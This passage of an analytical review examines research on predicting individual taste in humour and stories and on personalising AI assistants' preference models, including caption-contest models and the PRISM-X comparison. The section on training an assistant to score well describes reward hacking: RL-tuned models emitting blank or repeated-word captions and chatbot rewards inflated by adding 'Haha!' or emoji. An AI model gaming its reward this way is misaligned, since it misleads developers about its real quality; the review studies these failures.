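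A lasting preference may still be too hard to detect in one person's data. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings by 1,396 people to estimate how much weight each person gave to features such as an answer's length. The average weight on length was 0.23, meaning that longer answers tended to get higher ratings, and the lasting differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people would prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. "Lasting" here means only that the preference carried over between conversations within a short study. For most features, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people, partly because people wanted different things from different requests.

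Chen and colleagues then split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each half. The two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. When the researchers simulated people whose weights really differed by as much as they had found, the correlation was still no higher than 0.04 for any feature, because the median participant had only six conversations. This supports the suggestion that Eldagla and colleagues may have had too few choices per person to gain anything from personal weights.

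Written comments were slightly more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Adding written comments from a person's other conversations to a pooled model raised its accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, the largest gain from any personal information that Chen and colleagues tried. Switching to a better pooled model raised accuracy by 1.11 percentage points.

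## Whether differences in taste follow groups of people

Grouping users might help with the shortage of data on each one. If tastes followed age or gender, a developer could train one model per group and place a new user by asking a question or two. If people fell into a few types, with similar tastes within each type, a handful of a user's choices might be enough to identify their type.

Three claims are easy to confuse: that groups differ on average, that people cluster by taste whatever their age or gender, and that knowing someone's group helps predict their choices. Groups can differ on average even when membership barely helps predict what an individual will choose. Suppose men rate a joke half a standard deviation higher than women on average. A study with 100 people of each sex would detect this difference about 94% of the time. Yet a random man would rate the joke higher than a random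 woman only 64% of the time, and gender would account for 6% of the variance in ratings.

To see what a model for each group could achieve, we can split private taste into a part that the person's group shares and a part that is the person's own:

$$p_{ij} = g_{G(i)j} + q_{ij}$$

Here $G(i)$ is the group that person $i$ belongs to. Let $\kappa$ be the share of the variance in private taste that comes from $g$. Our earlier estimates for jokes put shared appeal at about 10% of the variance and private taste at about 31%, leaving out rating habits. A perfect group model would then correctly predict this share of choices between two jokes:

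$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{0.10 + 0.31\,\kappa}$$

This is 60% if groups capture none of the private taste, 62% if they capture a tenth, 67% if they capture half and 72% if they capture all of it.

### Age and gender in ratings of humour

In *Crossing the Line*, Meaney (2020) proposed averaging humour ratings within age, gender or education groups, using whichever division gave the highest agreement. In a pilot, ten people aged 18 to 25 and ten aged 55 to 70 labelled 60 texts as humorous, offensive, both or other. Meaney saw a trend by age but no significant difference by gender.

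The example of the age trend is a joke that scores women's looks like a blackjack hand. Seven older people and three younger people labelled it only offensive, but another three younger people labelled it both humorous and offensive. The groups therefore differed mainly over whether it was also humorous. The participants played social media moderators, and Meaney told them they did not have to find a text funny to label it humorous, so the pilot is weak evidence of what they enjoyed.

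For the full HaHackathon dataset, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had five people from each of four age groups rate every text (*SemEval-2021 Task 7*). In a later analysis of 121,622 of these ratings, Meaney and colleagues found that people aged 26 to 40 were the most likely to give high humour ratings. Men gave higher ratings than women, but only in 53.3% of the pairs compared. These differences could just be rating habits that a group shares.

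Groups' different reactions to offence are a real difference in taste, because they change which jokes each group prefers. Women tended to find a joke less funny if they thought it generally offensive, whereas men showed almost no such tendency unless the joke offended them personally. The link between offence and lower humour ratings grew stronger with age. But it was weak overall, with correlations of −0.13 for general offence and −0.19 for personal offence, so offence explains less than 4% of the variance in funniness. The link might be even weaker for ordinary jokes, because the researchers deliberately included 1,000 jokes at the expense of common targets of hate speech.

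Men and women sometimes differed much more over a single joke, but many of these gaps are probably noise. Only about ten men and ten women rated each text on a scale from 1 to 5, and the variance among ratings of one text was typically 1.79. Their averages would then differ by at least a full point on about one text in ten by chance alone.

In a smaller study with a similar problem, *How to Evaluate Humorous Response Generation, Seriously?*, Braslavski, Blinov and colleagues (2018) had almost 300 volunteers and paid online workers rate 30 jokes in dialogue form. They recorded each person's age, gender and language proficiency, as well as the "Big Five" personality traits, according to Braslavski (2021). They concluded that demographics and the jokes' topics partly explain the variation in ratings. Personality questionnaires added little in Rosenbusch and Visser's larger study.

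*LOL NLP*, a lecture on computational humour (Braslavski, 2019), gives examples of the most divisive jokes. The one that most divided men and women was that the meaning of life is chocolate. With 30 jokes, however, at least one would show a statistically significant gender gap about 79% of the time even if gender made no difference. In a joke that divided native from non-native speakers, 10 died because he was in the middle of 9/11. Someone who doesn't recognise the date won't understand the joke, so this gap may reflect knowledge more than taste.

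Preferences among AI assistants also differ by age. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. These ranks don't show how much age affects one person's choice, because if the models were closely matched, a small change in the share of people who preferred each one could move them several places.

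### Five clusters of word humour

Gultchin, Patterson and colleagues (2019), in *Humor in Word Embeddings*, grouped people by taste and then looked at their age and gender. They had 1,678 Americans judge 216 words and phrases, which earlier rounds of voting had selected from 120,000. Each person saw the 216 six at a time and picked the funniest from each set, leaving 36. They narrowed the 36 to six in the same way, then chose one favourite.

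The researchers represented each word by an embedding, a list of 300 numbers learned from news articles so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. They represented each person's sense of humour by the average of the embeddings of the words that person had picked.

To test this on new words, the researchers took two people who had each passed over the other's favourite in the first round. They hid both favourites, averaged each person's other 35 picks, and tried to work out which favourite belonged to whom. If $\vec r_1$ and $\vec r_2$ are the two people's averages and $\vec v_1$ and $\vec v_2$ are the embeddings of their favourites, the match is correct when

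$$(\vec r_1 - \vec r_2)\cdot(\vec v_1 - \vec v_2) > 0$$

It was correct for 68.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It was still correct for 65.0% when using only the five other words that had reached each person's final round. The rate rose to 78.1% for people who had no picks in common, but only about one in 800 eligible pairs met this condition.

This is good evidence that some private taste in humour carries over to new items, because a pooled model would give each word the same score for both people and so do no better than chance at matching words to people. But 68.2% overstates how well the method would predict one person's choice, because each match combines evidence about two people. If the two pieces of evidence are independent and normally distributed, the equivalent accuracy for one person is about 63%.

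About 60% of all pairs of people had passed over each other's favourites. The figure would have been about 70% if everyone had chosen at random, so this is evidence of some shared taste, although Gultchin and colleagues take it as a sign of how much senses of humour differ.

Gultchin and colleagues then used an algorithm called k-means to sort people into five clusters by their average embeddings.

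| Cluster | Words its members favoured | Women | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Funny-sounding words, such as "gobbledegook" and "kerfuffle" | 70.3% | 38.6 |
| 2 | Odd nouns, such as "doohickey" and "squeegee" | 57.5% | 37.4 |
| 3 | Insults and toilet humour | 53.8% | 42.3 |
| 4 | Unfamiliar words, such as "codswallop" and "dabbawalas" | 52.4% | 37.2 |
| 5 | Words with sexual connotations | 35.2% | 34.7 |

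The algorithm had no information about age or gender, yet the shares of women in clusters 1 and 5 and the mean ages in clusters 3 and 5 were further from average than in any of ten million random divisions of the same people. Average tastes in words therefore differ by age and gender.

Gender is still a poor guide to a person's cluster. If the clusters were equal in size, guessing cluster 1 for every woman and cluster 5 for every man would be right 27% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing at random. The clusters may also not be distinct types of people, since k-means would produce five clusters even if tastes varied smoothly.

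### Lay readers and literary experts

Taste might differ more by expertise than by age or gender. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five datasets in which 101 readers judged 1,471 stories written by people and AI models. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of themes and emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which of two stories the reader had rated higher. They then clustered readers by how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

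The readers formed two clusters. The first, mostly general readers, gave more weight to sentence structure and readability, while the second, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and emotional tone.

| Dataset | Readers | Stories | Human writers | Main cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | 68 business students | Film synopses of about 80 words | Contributors to film databases | First |
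| HANNA | 10 online workers | Stories from one-sentence prompts | Average writers | First |
| Confederacy | 10 creative writing students | Comic stories from a single prompt | Writing students | Mixed |
| PronvsPrompt | 6 literary experts | Film synopses of about 600 words | The novelist Patricio Pron | Second |
| TTCW | 7 critics and writers | Stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words | *New Yorker* authors | Second |

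Experts and general readers judged different stories, so the clusters could reflect differences between the stories instead of between the readers. In PronvsPrompt, the critics preferred the AI's synopsis in 13% of comparisons. Pron's synopses were much less cheerful than GPT-4's, with average sentiment scores of 0.05 and 0.78. A random forest could therefore predict the critics' choices from emotional tone even if they had chosen Pron for his plots. In SLM, the gap in tone was about half as large, and the AI's sentences had a more complex structure than the human ones, so sentence structure was more useful for predicting choices there.

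Marco and colleagues argue that the pattern is robust because it appears across varied datasets. The two expert datasets did cluster together despite their different formats, which gives their argument some support. But four datasets can be divided into two groups in only seven ways, so a random division would separate experts from general readers one time in seven. TTCW and PronvsPrompt also both compare stories by accomplished authors with more cheerful ones by chatbots, so the stories themselves may explain why the two clustered together. To separate the readers' tastes from the effects of the stories, both kinds of reader would have to judge the same stories.

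Even if the clusters are real, training one model for each cluster might not work. The random forest's importance scores show how much a feature matters to a reader, but not whether the reader likes it. Someone who loves long sentences and someone who hates them could belong to the same cluster, and a model trained on both would serve at least one of them badly.

### How much variation remains inside a group

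Nearly all the variation in humour ratings is within demographic groups. Men gave higher ratings in 53.3% of pairs, which corresponds to a gap between men and women of at most 0.12 standard deviations if ratings are normally distributed. This gap would explain less than half a percent of the variance in individual ratings, though gender may matter more for particular jokes. Age and gender also played only a weak role in the film ratings that Wallisch and Whritner collected.

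Clusters based on taste could capture much more, but only if people differ in few ways. If private taste varied along one normally distributed dimension, dividing people at the average would capture 64% of its variance ($2/\pi$). If it varied equally along ten unrelated dimensions, the best division into two groups would capture only 6%. By the formula for jokes above, a perfect two-group model would be right 68% of the time in the first case and 61% in the second, compared with 60% for a perfect pooled model.

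Direct tests of prediction have used judgements other than humour. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) is named after the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group's average is true of its members. The researchers trained a model to predict whether each of 5,002 people would call an online comment toxic, with a separate network layer for each person. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. These layers did not significantly improve the predictions and worked no better than layers for randomly assembled groups. For men, accuracy was 68.0 out of 100 without group layers, 67.7 with layers for real gender groups and 67.6 with layers for random groups.

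That model already had about 22 ratings from each person on average, so demographics might still have helped with someone new. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* by training a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The raters had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were. These judgements may depend on demographics more or less than enjoyment does. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions slightly. Adding a number that identified each person improved them much more, and including demographics as well made almost no further difference.

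For new raters, adding demographics to the text brought a negligible gain. Most of the benefit for familiar raters had come from people whose unique combination of attributes let the model identify them individually.

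## What models trained on pooled votes about jokes and stories learn

Since demographics add little to predictions of one person's choices, most developers who want a model to judge humour train it on everybody's votes. The best-studied votes come from the *New Yorker*'s caption contest. Each week the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in about 6,000 suggestions. Editors remove captions that are offensive or plainly not humorous. Visitors to a website rate the rest as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3), and the editors use these ratings to choose the winners. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released 284 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from 365 contests.

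An algorithm shows promising captions to more voters, so the top 5% receive an average of 821 ratings each and the bottom half about 85. The mean of 821 ratings on a three-point scale has a standard error of at most 0.035 points. The top ten captions in a contest average 1.82, compared with 1.21 for all captions, and chance can't explain a gap that large.

Even so, many voters don't find the crowd's favourites funny. On this scale, the share of "unfunny" votes minus the share of "funny" votes equals 2 minus the average rating. For the top ten captions, the "unfunny" share is therefore about 18 percentage points higher than the "funny" share.

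### Learning the crowd's ranking

In the usual test, a model must pick the funnier of two captions for the same cartoon, one that voters ranked in the top 10 and one they ranked between 1000 and 1009. Of the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested on such pairs, GPT-4 Turbo did best, picking the higher-ranked caption 67% of the time.

*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* raised this to 82.4% in three steps. The first step corrected the written descriptions of the cartoons that the language model relied on. GPT-4o had written most of them, and 89 of the 379 contained errors. It once mistook a snake swallowing a calf-like animal for a turtle. With corrected descriptions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70% to 73%. The second step added explanations of why each caption might be funny. Explanations by o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, raised accuracy to 76%, while GPT-4o's own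 explanations lowered it to 71%.

The third step, training GPT-4o on the crowd's preferences, made the largest difference. The researchers trained the model on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 other cartoons. Its accuracy was 79.4% without explanations and 82.4% with them.

Describing the audience to the model was far less effective. The best of the researchers' nine personas, a lawyer in her fifties who had grown up reading the magazine, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5%, but on only 200 pairs, where chance could easily produce a three-point difference. On the full test, GPT-4o scored 67.3% with the best persona, worked examples and explanations combined. Telling it to be Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who scored 85% himself, made no difference.

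He was one of five experts who took a similar test. The researchers also tried a harder version, which compared captions ranked 30–39 with captions ranked 300–309.

| Judge | Ranks far apart | Ranks closer together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompting only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o trained on the crowd's preferences | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average expert | 78% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote of the five experts | 84% | 66% |
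| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The trained model did slightly better than the average expert and slightly worse than the best one. But the experts judged only 50 pairs of each kind, so differences of a few points mean little. The researchers also asked the experts which caption was funnier, whereas the model was trained to predict the votes, so some of the experts' "errors" may be differences in taste. On the closer pairs, two experts agreed with each other 68% of the time on average, while the average expert agreed with the crowd only 62% of the time, so the experts, like the film critics, may share tastes that the public doesn't.

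In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) taught a publicly downloadable model to work out what is odd about a cartoon and how a caption makes sense of it. They then rewarded it for choosing the crowd's favourite, with smaller rewards for reasoning that referred to the picture and followed captionists' advice on style. It picked the crowd's favourite 76.1% of the time, more often than non-experts or any other model they tested. This figure is not directly comparable with 82.4%, because the test used a different set of pairs.

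### From the crowd to one person

All these tests score models against the crowd's ranking, so they show that a model can learn a crowd's average taste in jokes, but not that it can predict any one voter's choices. We can roughly estimate the difference.

Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of $c$ with the captions' shared appeal, and that both follow normal distributions. If two captions differ in shared appeal by $g$ standard deviations, the model picks the crowd's favourite with probability

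$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,g}{\sqrt{2(1-c^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a contest with 6,000 captions, the two groups in the easier test are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, and those in the harder test about 0.9. With $c$ at 0.5, the formula gives 81% and 64%, close to the trained model's actual results. The model's lower accuracy on closer pairs is therefore what we would expect from the smaller gap, with no change in its skill.

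The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.4 between one expert's taste and the crowd's. Two people who each correlate with the crowd at 0.4 would correlate with each other at 0.16, which is within our earlier range for jokes. If the model's errors are unrelated to a person's private taste, its correlation with that person is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. The table applies this to two captions drawn at random from a contest.

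| Model | Correlation with the crowd | Matches the crowd's order | Matches one person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompting only | about 0.25 | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-4o trained on the crowd's preferences | about 0.5 | 67% | 56% |
| Perfect pooled model | 1 | 100% | 63% |

A model that predicts the crowd's ranking with 82.4% accuracy therefore predicts about 56% of one person's choices between two random captions. Correcting its remaining errors about shared taste would add about seven points. A perfect personal model might add another nine, reaching the 72% we estimated earlier for choices between jokes.

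One result gives a limit that doesn't depend on these assumptions. Zhang and colleagues paid online workers to judge pairs from the easier test, where the captions were far apart in rank, and the workers picked the crowd's favourite only 61% of the time. A model that knew the crowd's ranking perfectly would therefore have predicted 61% of their choices. Some workers may have been careless, but they also differed from the contest's voters, who choose to spend their free time rating *New Yorker* captions and whose average taste may not be the public's.

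### What popular jokes and stories have in common

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what such models learn from votes. They collected 317 million judgements in seven fields, including 76 million votes on jokes from Reddit. They trained one model on the full texts and another only on scores for criteria that can be put into words, such as whether a joke misleads the reader before revealing its point.

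They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen popular text above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the learnable preference that the criteria capture is

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For Reddit's short stories, the two AUCs were 0.665 and 0.792, which gives a share of 57%. For jokes, the share was about 85%. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. The two strongest criteria for jokes were how likely people were to share the joke and how well it used misdirection, but each had an AUC of only about 0.61.

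The 85% is a share of what the full model could predict. It doesn't measure what makes a particular person laugh, because Spangher and colleagues leave personal preference in the error term with noise. Votes also depend on things other than quality, such as the time of posting. Adjusting for 70 features that the researchers judged irrelevant to quality lowered the full model's AUC for stories by about 0.05.

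### When models miss shared taste

A model can fail to predict someone's choice because that person's taste is unusual or because the model has misjudged what most people like. Personalisation addresses only the first problem. A test can detect the second only if it includes pairs on which people largely agree.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a test of this kind called WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English or Chinese, including stories, poems and humour. The researchers removed texts with obvious errors and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

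Four standard preference models chose the preferred text only 52.7% of the time on average. Of three models that wrote out their reasoning before judging, one reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The other two scored between 50% and 63%, so the result does not show a success for reasoning models in general, though it is often quoted as one. Fourteen general-purpose language models averaged 53.9%, and OpenAI's o3, which also reasons before answering, scored 48.1% in English. On humorous texts, the best model scored 73% in English and 68% in Chinese, while the standard models averaged 57% and 49%.

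Personal taste can't explain why the standard models did so badly, because the best model correctly predicted many of the same labels. But that model may not have relied only on literary quality. The preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so the texts were only loosely matched for length, and the model may have used length to predict some of the labels. One of the four standard models was built to score mathematics, so its poor performance on poetry is unsurprising.

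The evidence from the card game *Cards Against Humanity* is less clear-cut. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 4,947 rounds from an online version of the game. In each round, a player had picked the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence, and the models had to do the same. They matched the player's choice 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, but matched each other 21% to 45% of the time. Fettach and colleagues suggest that the models have converged on a sense of humour that differs from people's.

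Higher agreement between models does not establish this, because two perfect pooled models would always agree with each other and still often miss an individual player's choice. If people's ratings of the cards correlate at 0.10 to 0.20, as their ratings of jokes do, two players would pick the same card in only about 13% to 16% of rounds, and a perfect pooled model would match a player's choice in roughly 21% to 27%. The language models therefore predicted a player's choice about as well as another player might have.

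Always picking the card that had won most often in other rounds, without reading the sentence, matched the player's choice 19% of the time, more often than any of the models did. This is better evidence that the models misjudged shared taste. Four of the five models also chose cards about bodily functions more often than players did, in 31% to 40% of rounds compared with 21%. This shared preference may explain some of the agreement between models. Some models also favoured cards in certain positions, but this can't have produced the agreement, because Fettach and colleagues compared runs with the cards in different orders.

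### Training an assistant to score well

Mistakes about shared taste matter more when a developer trains an assistant to maximise a preference model's score. Lange (2026) tried this with the *New Yorker* data in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Lange first trained a preference model on pairs of captions with clearly different ratings. It picked the crowd's favourite in 65% of new pairs. Across all the captions for a cartoon, its scores correlated only weakly with the crowd's ratings, at about 0.2 (converted from the rank correlation Lange reports).

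Lange then trained a language model to imitate the top tenth of human captions, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward combined the preference model's score with a measure of how surprising and relevant a caption was. Forty-six people each ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons, giving 920 rankings. They put a highly rated human caption first 66.4% of the time, the imitation-trained model's caption 18.9%, and the caption from reinforcement learning 14.7%. In direct comparisons between the two AI captions, people preferred the one from imitation training 51.8% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

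The reinforcement learning had barely changed the model. In repeated runs, more than 70% of its captions were identical to those it had written before. When Lange made the training steps a hundred times larger and used only the preference model's score as the reward, that score rose from 0.85 to 1.09, but the captions for all 44 test cartoons were identical. Other runs produced blank captions or repeated the word "myth" over and over. Lange added examples of such nonsense, with the lowest possible rating, to the preference model's training data. The new preference model ranked real captions less accurately and still scored some nonsense above them.

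Lange also examined the ten test cartoons on which the preference model disagreed most with the voters. In seven cases the model had made a recognisable mistake, such as missing a caption's connection to the picture or penalising unusual spelling. One cartoon shows hunters camping on a mammoth's back. Voters preferred "Pachydermatologists", which is funny only if you see the hunters as skin parasites, but the model scored a standard joke about skin treatment higher. In the other three cases, both captions fitted the picture and the disagreement could have been a matter of taste. The model had also learned to give lower scores to captions that contained their writer's username, and deleting the username raised the score 70.5% of the time. Giving each user their own weights would not correct such mistakes if the weights used the same faulty features.

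The people in the study also disagreed much more about some cartoons than others. They preferred the human caption to the one from reinforcement learning 87% of the time for the 13 cartoons with the most agreement, and 64% of the time for the other seven. Lange attributes some of the disagreement to differences in what people know. One human caption makes sense only to people who know that drivers test rocket-powered cars on salt flats. A personal model might learn that a user dislikes such captions when the user just missed the reference. Some of the disagreement may also be noise.

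A scorer that isn't trained on votes can have similar weaknesses. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tried to reward a chatbot for being funny in everyday conversations about office tasks. A second language model played the audience, and the reward rose with the probability that this model's next reply would begin with laughter. Larson then looked for ways to earn the reward without being funny. Adding "Haha!" to the chatbot's own message raised the logarithm of that probability by 6.36 on average, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 580. The chatbot also scored higher when its conversation partner had laughed earlier, whether or not the chatbot had done anything amusing.

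Deleting laughter from both speakers' messages before scoring them fixed most of this, but three emoji and the emoticon "xD" still worked. Larson had also tried a reward for replies that were surprising but fitted the conversation. It accepted 13 of 50 replies whose words were in random order, and 12 of 50 witty ones. A check for fluent language caught the scrambled replies, but combining it with the original reward also ruled out some of the witty ones.

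Larson planted these tricks, and the trained chatbot did not learn to exploit the ones that still worked. It also didn't clearly become funnier. Its overall score, which also covered staying on topic and avoiding repetition, rose from 0.65 to 0.74, but the humour part rose by only 0.009, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. No panel of people rated the chatbot's humour, so people may not notice even that small gain.

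Larson also considered using a scorer trained on the *New Yorker* votes. It could rank captions for new cartoons, but in conversation it tended to give higher scores to replies that the audience model rated less funny. Larson's judgements of a sample of replies favoured the audience model. This was one person's opinion, but it suggests that what a model learns from votes on cartoon captions may not apply to jokes in conversation, even for the average user.

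## Whether people prefer an assistant tuned to them

A personal model can help only where people want different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how often that happens with everyday chatbot requests. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". For 50 of the requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers.

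### Agreement about open-ended answers

In the comparisons, people could strongly or slightly prefer either answer, or call the two similar. Jiang and colleagues measured the spread of these responses with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of people who picked option $k$. Entropy is 0 when everyone picks the same option and 2.32 when people split evenly among all five. Entropy tended towards the upper end of this range, and for some pairs people picked all five options about equally often.

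This overstates how often people wanted different answers, because entropy counts a strong and a slight preference for the same answer as disagreement. If ten people strongly prefer answer A, ten slightly prefer it and five call the answers similar, entropy is 1.52, although nobody prefers B. It is only 1.00 if 13 people strongly prefer A and 12 strongly prefer B.

The researchers also checked how well six leading preference models matched people's average judgements, both on all 500 pairs and on the most contested ones. Their measure of how contested a pair was is

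$$1 - \frac{\max(a,b) + t/2}{n} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{|a-b|}{2n}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of people who preferred each answer, $t$ is the number who called them similar, and $n$ is the total. The right-hand side follows because $a$, $b$ and $t$ add up to $n$. It depends only on how close the vote was, so a pair that everyone calls similar counts as just as contested as one that splits people down the middle. A personal model could help only with the split.

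Choosing pairs with close votes also lowers the correlations automatically, since it leaves less variation in people's average preferences to predict. If those averages follow a normal distribution, keeping the 65% of pairs with the closest votes cuts their variance to $v = 0.26$ of what it was. A model whose skill hasn't changed would then see its correlation fall from $c$ to

$$c' = \frac{c\sqrt{v}}{\sqrt{c^2 v + 1 - c^2}}$$

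The table compares this expected correlation with the actual one for five of the six preference models. It leaves out the sixth, which had a correlation of only 0.05 to begin with.

| Preference model | All 500 pairs | 325 most contested pairs | Expected on contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
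| Nemotron 70B | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B, version 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The narrower range alone would produce about two thirds of the average fall. Chance could explain the rest, because a correlation over 325 pairs has a standard error of about 0.055. We therefore doubt Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that contested answers are a special weakness of these models.

The low correlations on all 500 pairs are more worrying. The probability that an ordinary language model, Tulu 3 70B, gave to the words of each answer correlated with people's preferences at 0.46, higher than any of the six models built to predict preferences. Because the test used the average of 25 people, individual taste can explain little of this failure, and the preference models predicted poorly what people in general like.

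### Preferences that users state

Pitis and colleagues argued for pooling on the grounds that users can put what they want into the prompt. That argument holds only if a preference model adjusts its scores when the prompt changes. Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 models on this in *RMGAP*. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had language models write four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then a new request to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one request is for a precise legal definition, and another is for an explanation aimed at teenagers at a community safety workshop.

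The best preference model chose the matching answer over one of the others 70% of the time. The highest score for ranking the matching answer above all three others was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. Rewording a request without changing its meaning often changed the ranking too. The model that was most accurate on pairs ranked all four answers in the same order across three wordings of a request only 58% of the time. A much larger general-purpose model was about as accurate, but its ranking stayed the same only 16% of the time.

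Some of these errors may be faulty labels, since a language model rather than users decided which answer suited which request. Zhou and Li did check a fifth of the tasks by hand. They tested only models that anyone can download, so leading commercial models might do better. Even so, some of the apparent need for personal models may come from models failing to use what the user has already said. A developer could fix that for all users at once, without storing information about any of them.

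### Four assistants compared blind

PRISM-X is the most direct test of whether people prefer an assistant trained on their own past choices. It builds on the PRISM dataset from late 2023, which used 21 language models instructed to write fewer than 50 words. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the PRISM participants, from 52 countries, to try four assistants. All four were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, mostly the small 8-billion-parameter model.

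Each participant held conversations on a subject of their choice, on their values, on a controversial issue and on their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they wrote an opening prompt, saw all four assistants' answers without knowing which was which, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100.

| Assistant | What it learned about users | First choices | Rating compared with the base |
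|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Everyone's PRISM choices, plus an embedding for this user (P-DPO) | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | Everyone's PRISM choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | Nothing beyond Meta's own training | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personalised prompting | A written description of this user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

People clearly preferred both tuned assistants to the base assistant in all four kinds of conversation, including the one about wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. But the pooled assistant's gain in ratings was three quarters as large as the personal assistant's.

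The remaining advantage was small on every measure. Of the first choices that went to one of the two tuned assistants, 52.7% went to the personal one, which is at the edge of statistical significance. After the full conversations, people did not rank it first significantly more often than the pooled one. They did rate it significantly higher, by 1.46 points on a 100-point scale. On average, they said they would pay ten cents more for a weekly subscription to the personal assistant. The simulated users in Li and colleagues' test of P-DPO favoured the personalised assistants far more strongly.

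Describing the user in the prompt worked badly. Assistants given only a user's demographic details, such as age, gender and employment status, averaged a rating of 52. Those also given GPT-4o's summary of the user's past conversations, ratings and stated wishes averaged 59, while the personal assistant averaged 65. The low score for demographics fits the earlier finding that they do little to predict one person's choices. But these assistants also wrote the shortest answers, and length turned out to affect ratings a great deal.

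The participants also picked the opening answer that felt most personalised to them, and in 79% of cases it was the one they liked best. People may call an answer personal largely because they like it, so a developer who asks users whether an assistant's answers feel personalised may learn little about whether they are.

### How consistent the participants were

If people reported their preferences carelessly, a small measured lead could understate the real one. Participants ranked and rated the same four conversations within minutes, yet their rankings and ratings gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time. Rankings and ratings agreed on the order of roughly 78% of all pairs of assistants.

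We can use this figure to estimate how much noise weakened the result. If each report of a preference between two assistants is right with probability $q$, and errors are independent, two reports match with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. A match rate of about 78% gives $q \approx 0.88$. Correcting for errors at that rate would raise the personal assistant's share from 52.7% to about 54%, so its advantage would still be small.

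People's behaviour was an even poorer guide to which assistant they said they liked best. Kirk and colleagues recorded which assistant each participant wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each. These signals matched the participant's stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This makes behaviour a weak substitute for ratings when developers have few of them.

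Participants found it more acceptable for an assistant to learn their preferences from explicit ratings or statements than to infer them from sources such as chat history, demographics or psychological traits. The average acceptability scores were 74 and 53 out of 100, respectively. The more acceptable methods also take more effort from users, who have to rate outputs or state their preferences.

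### Longer answers and flattery

Much of the tuned assistants' advantage over the base came with longer answers. Their opening answers averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base and 262 for personalised prompting. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. An extra 49 characters would therefore multiply the odds by

$$1.57^{0.49} \approx 1.25$$

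The pooled assistant's odds of being chosen were 1.31 times the base's, and the personal assistant's were 1.46 times. So length could account for most of the pooled assistant's lead in first choices and more than half of the personal assistant's. It probably can't explain the difference between these two assistants, because their openings were about equally long.

The personal assistant kept a significant lead over the base after an adjustment for length. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning to individuals has benefits beyond longer text. However, the personal assistant had also learned from everyone else's choices, so its lead could come from those. A stronger test would give some participants an assistant with another user's embedding. If they liked it just as much, the embedding would not be capturing their own taste.

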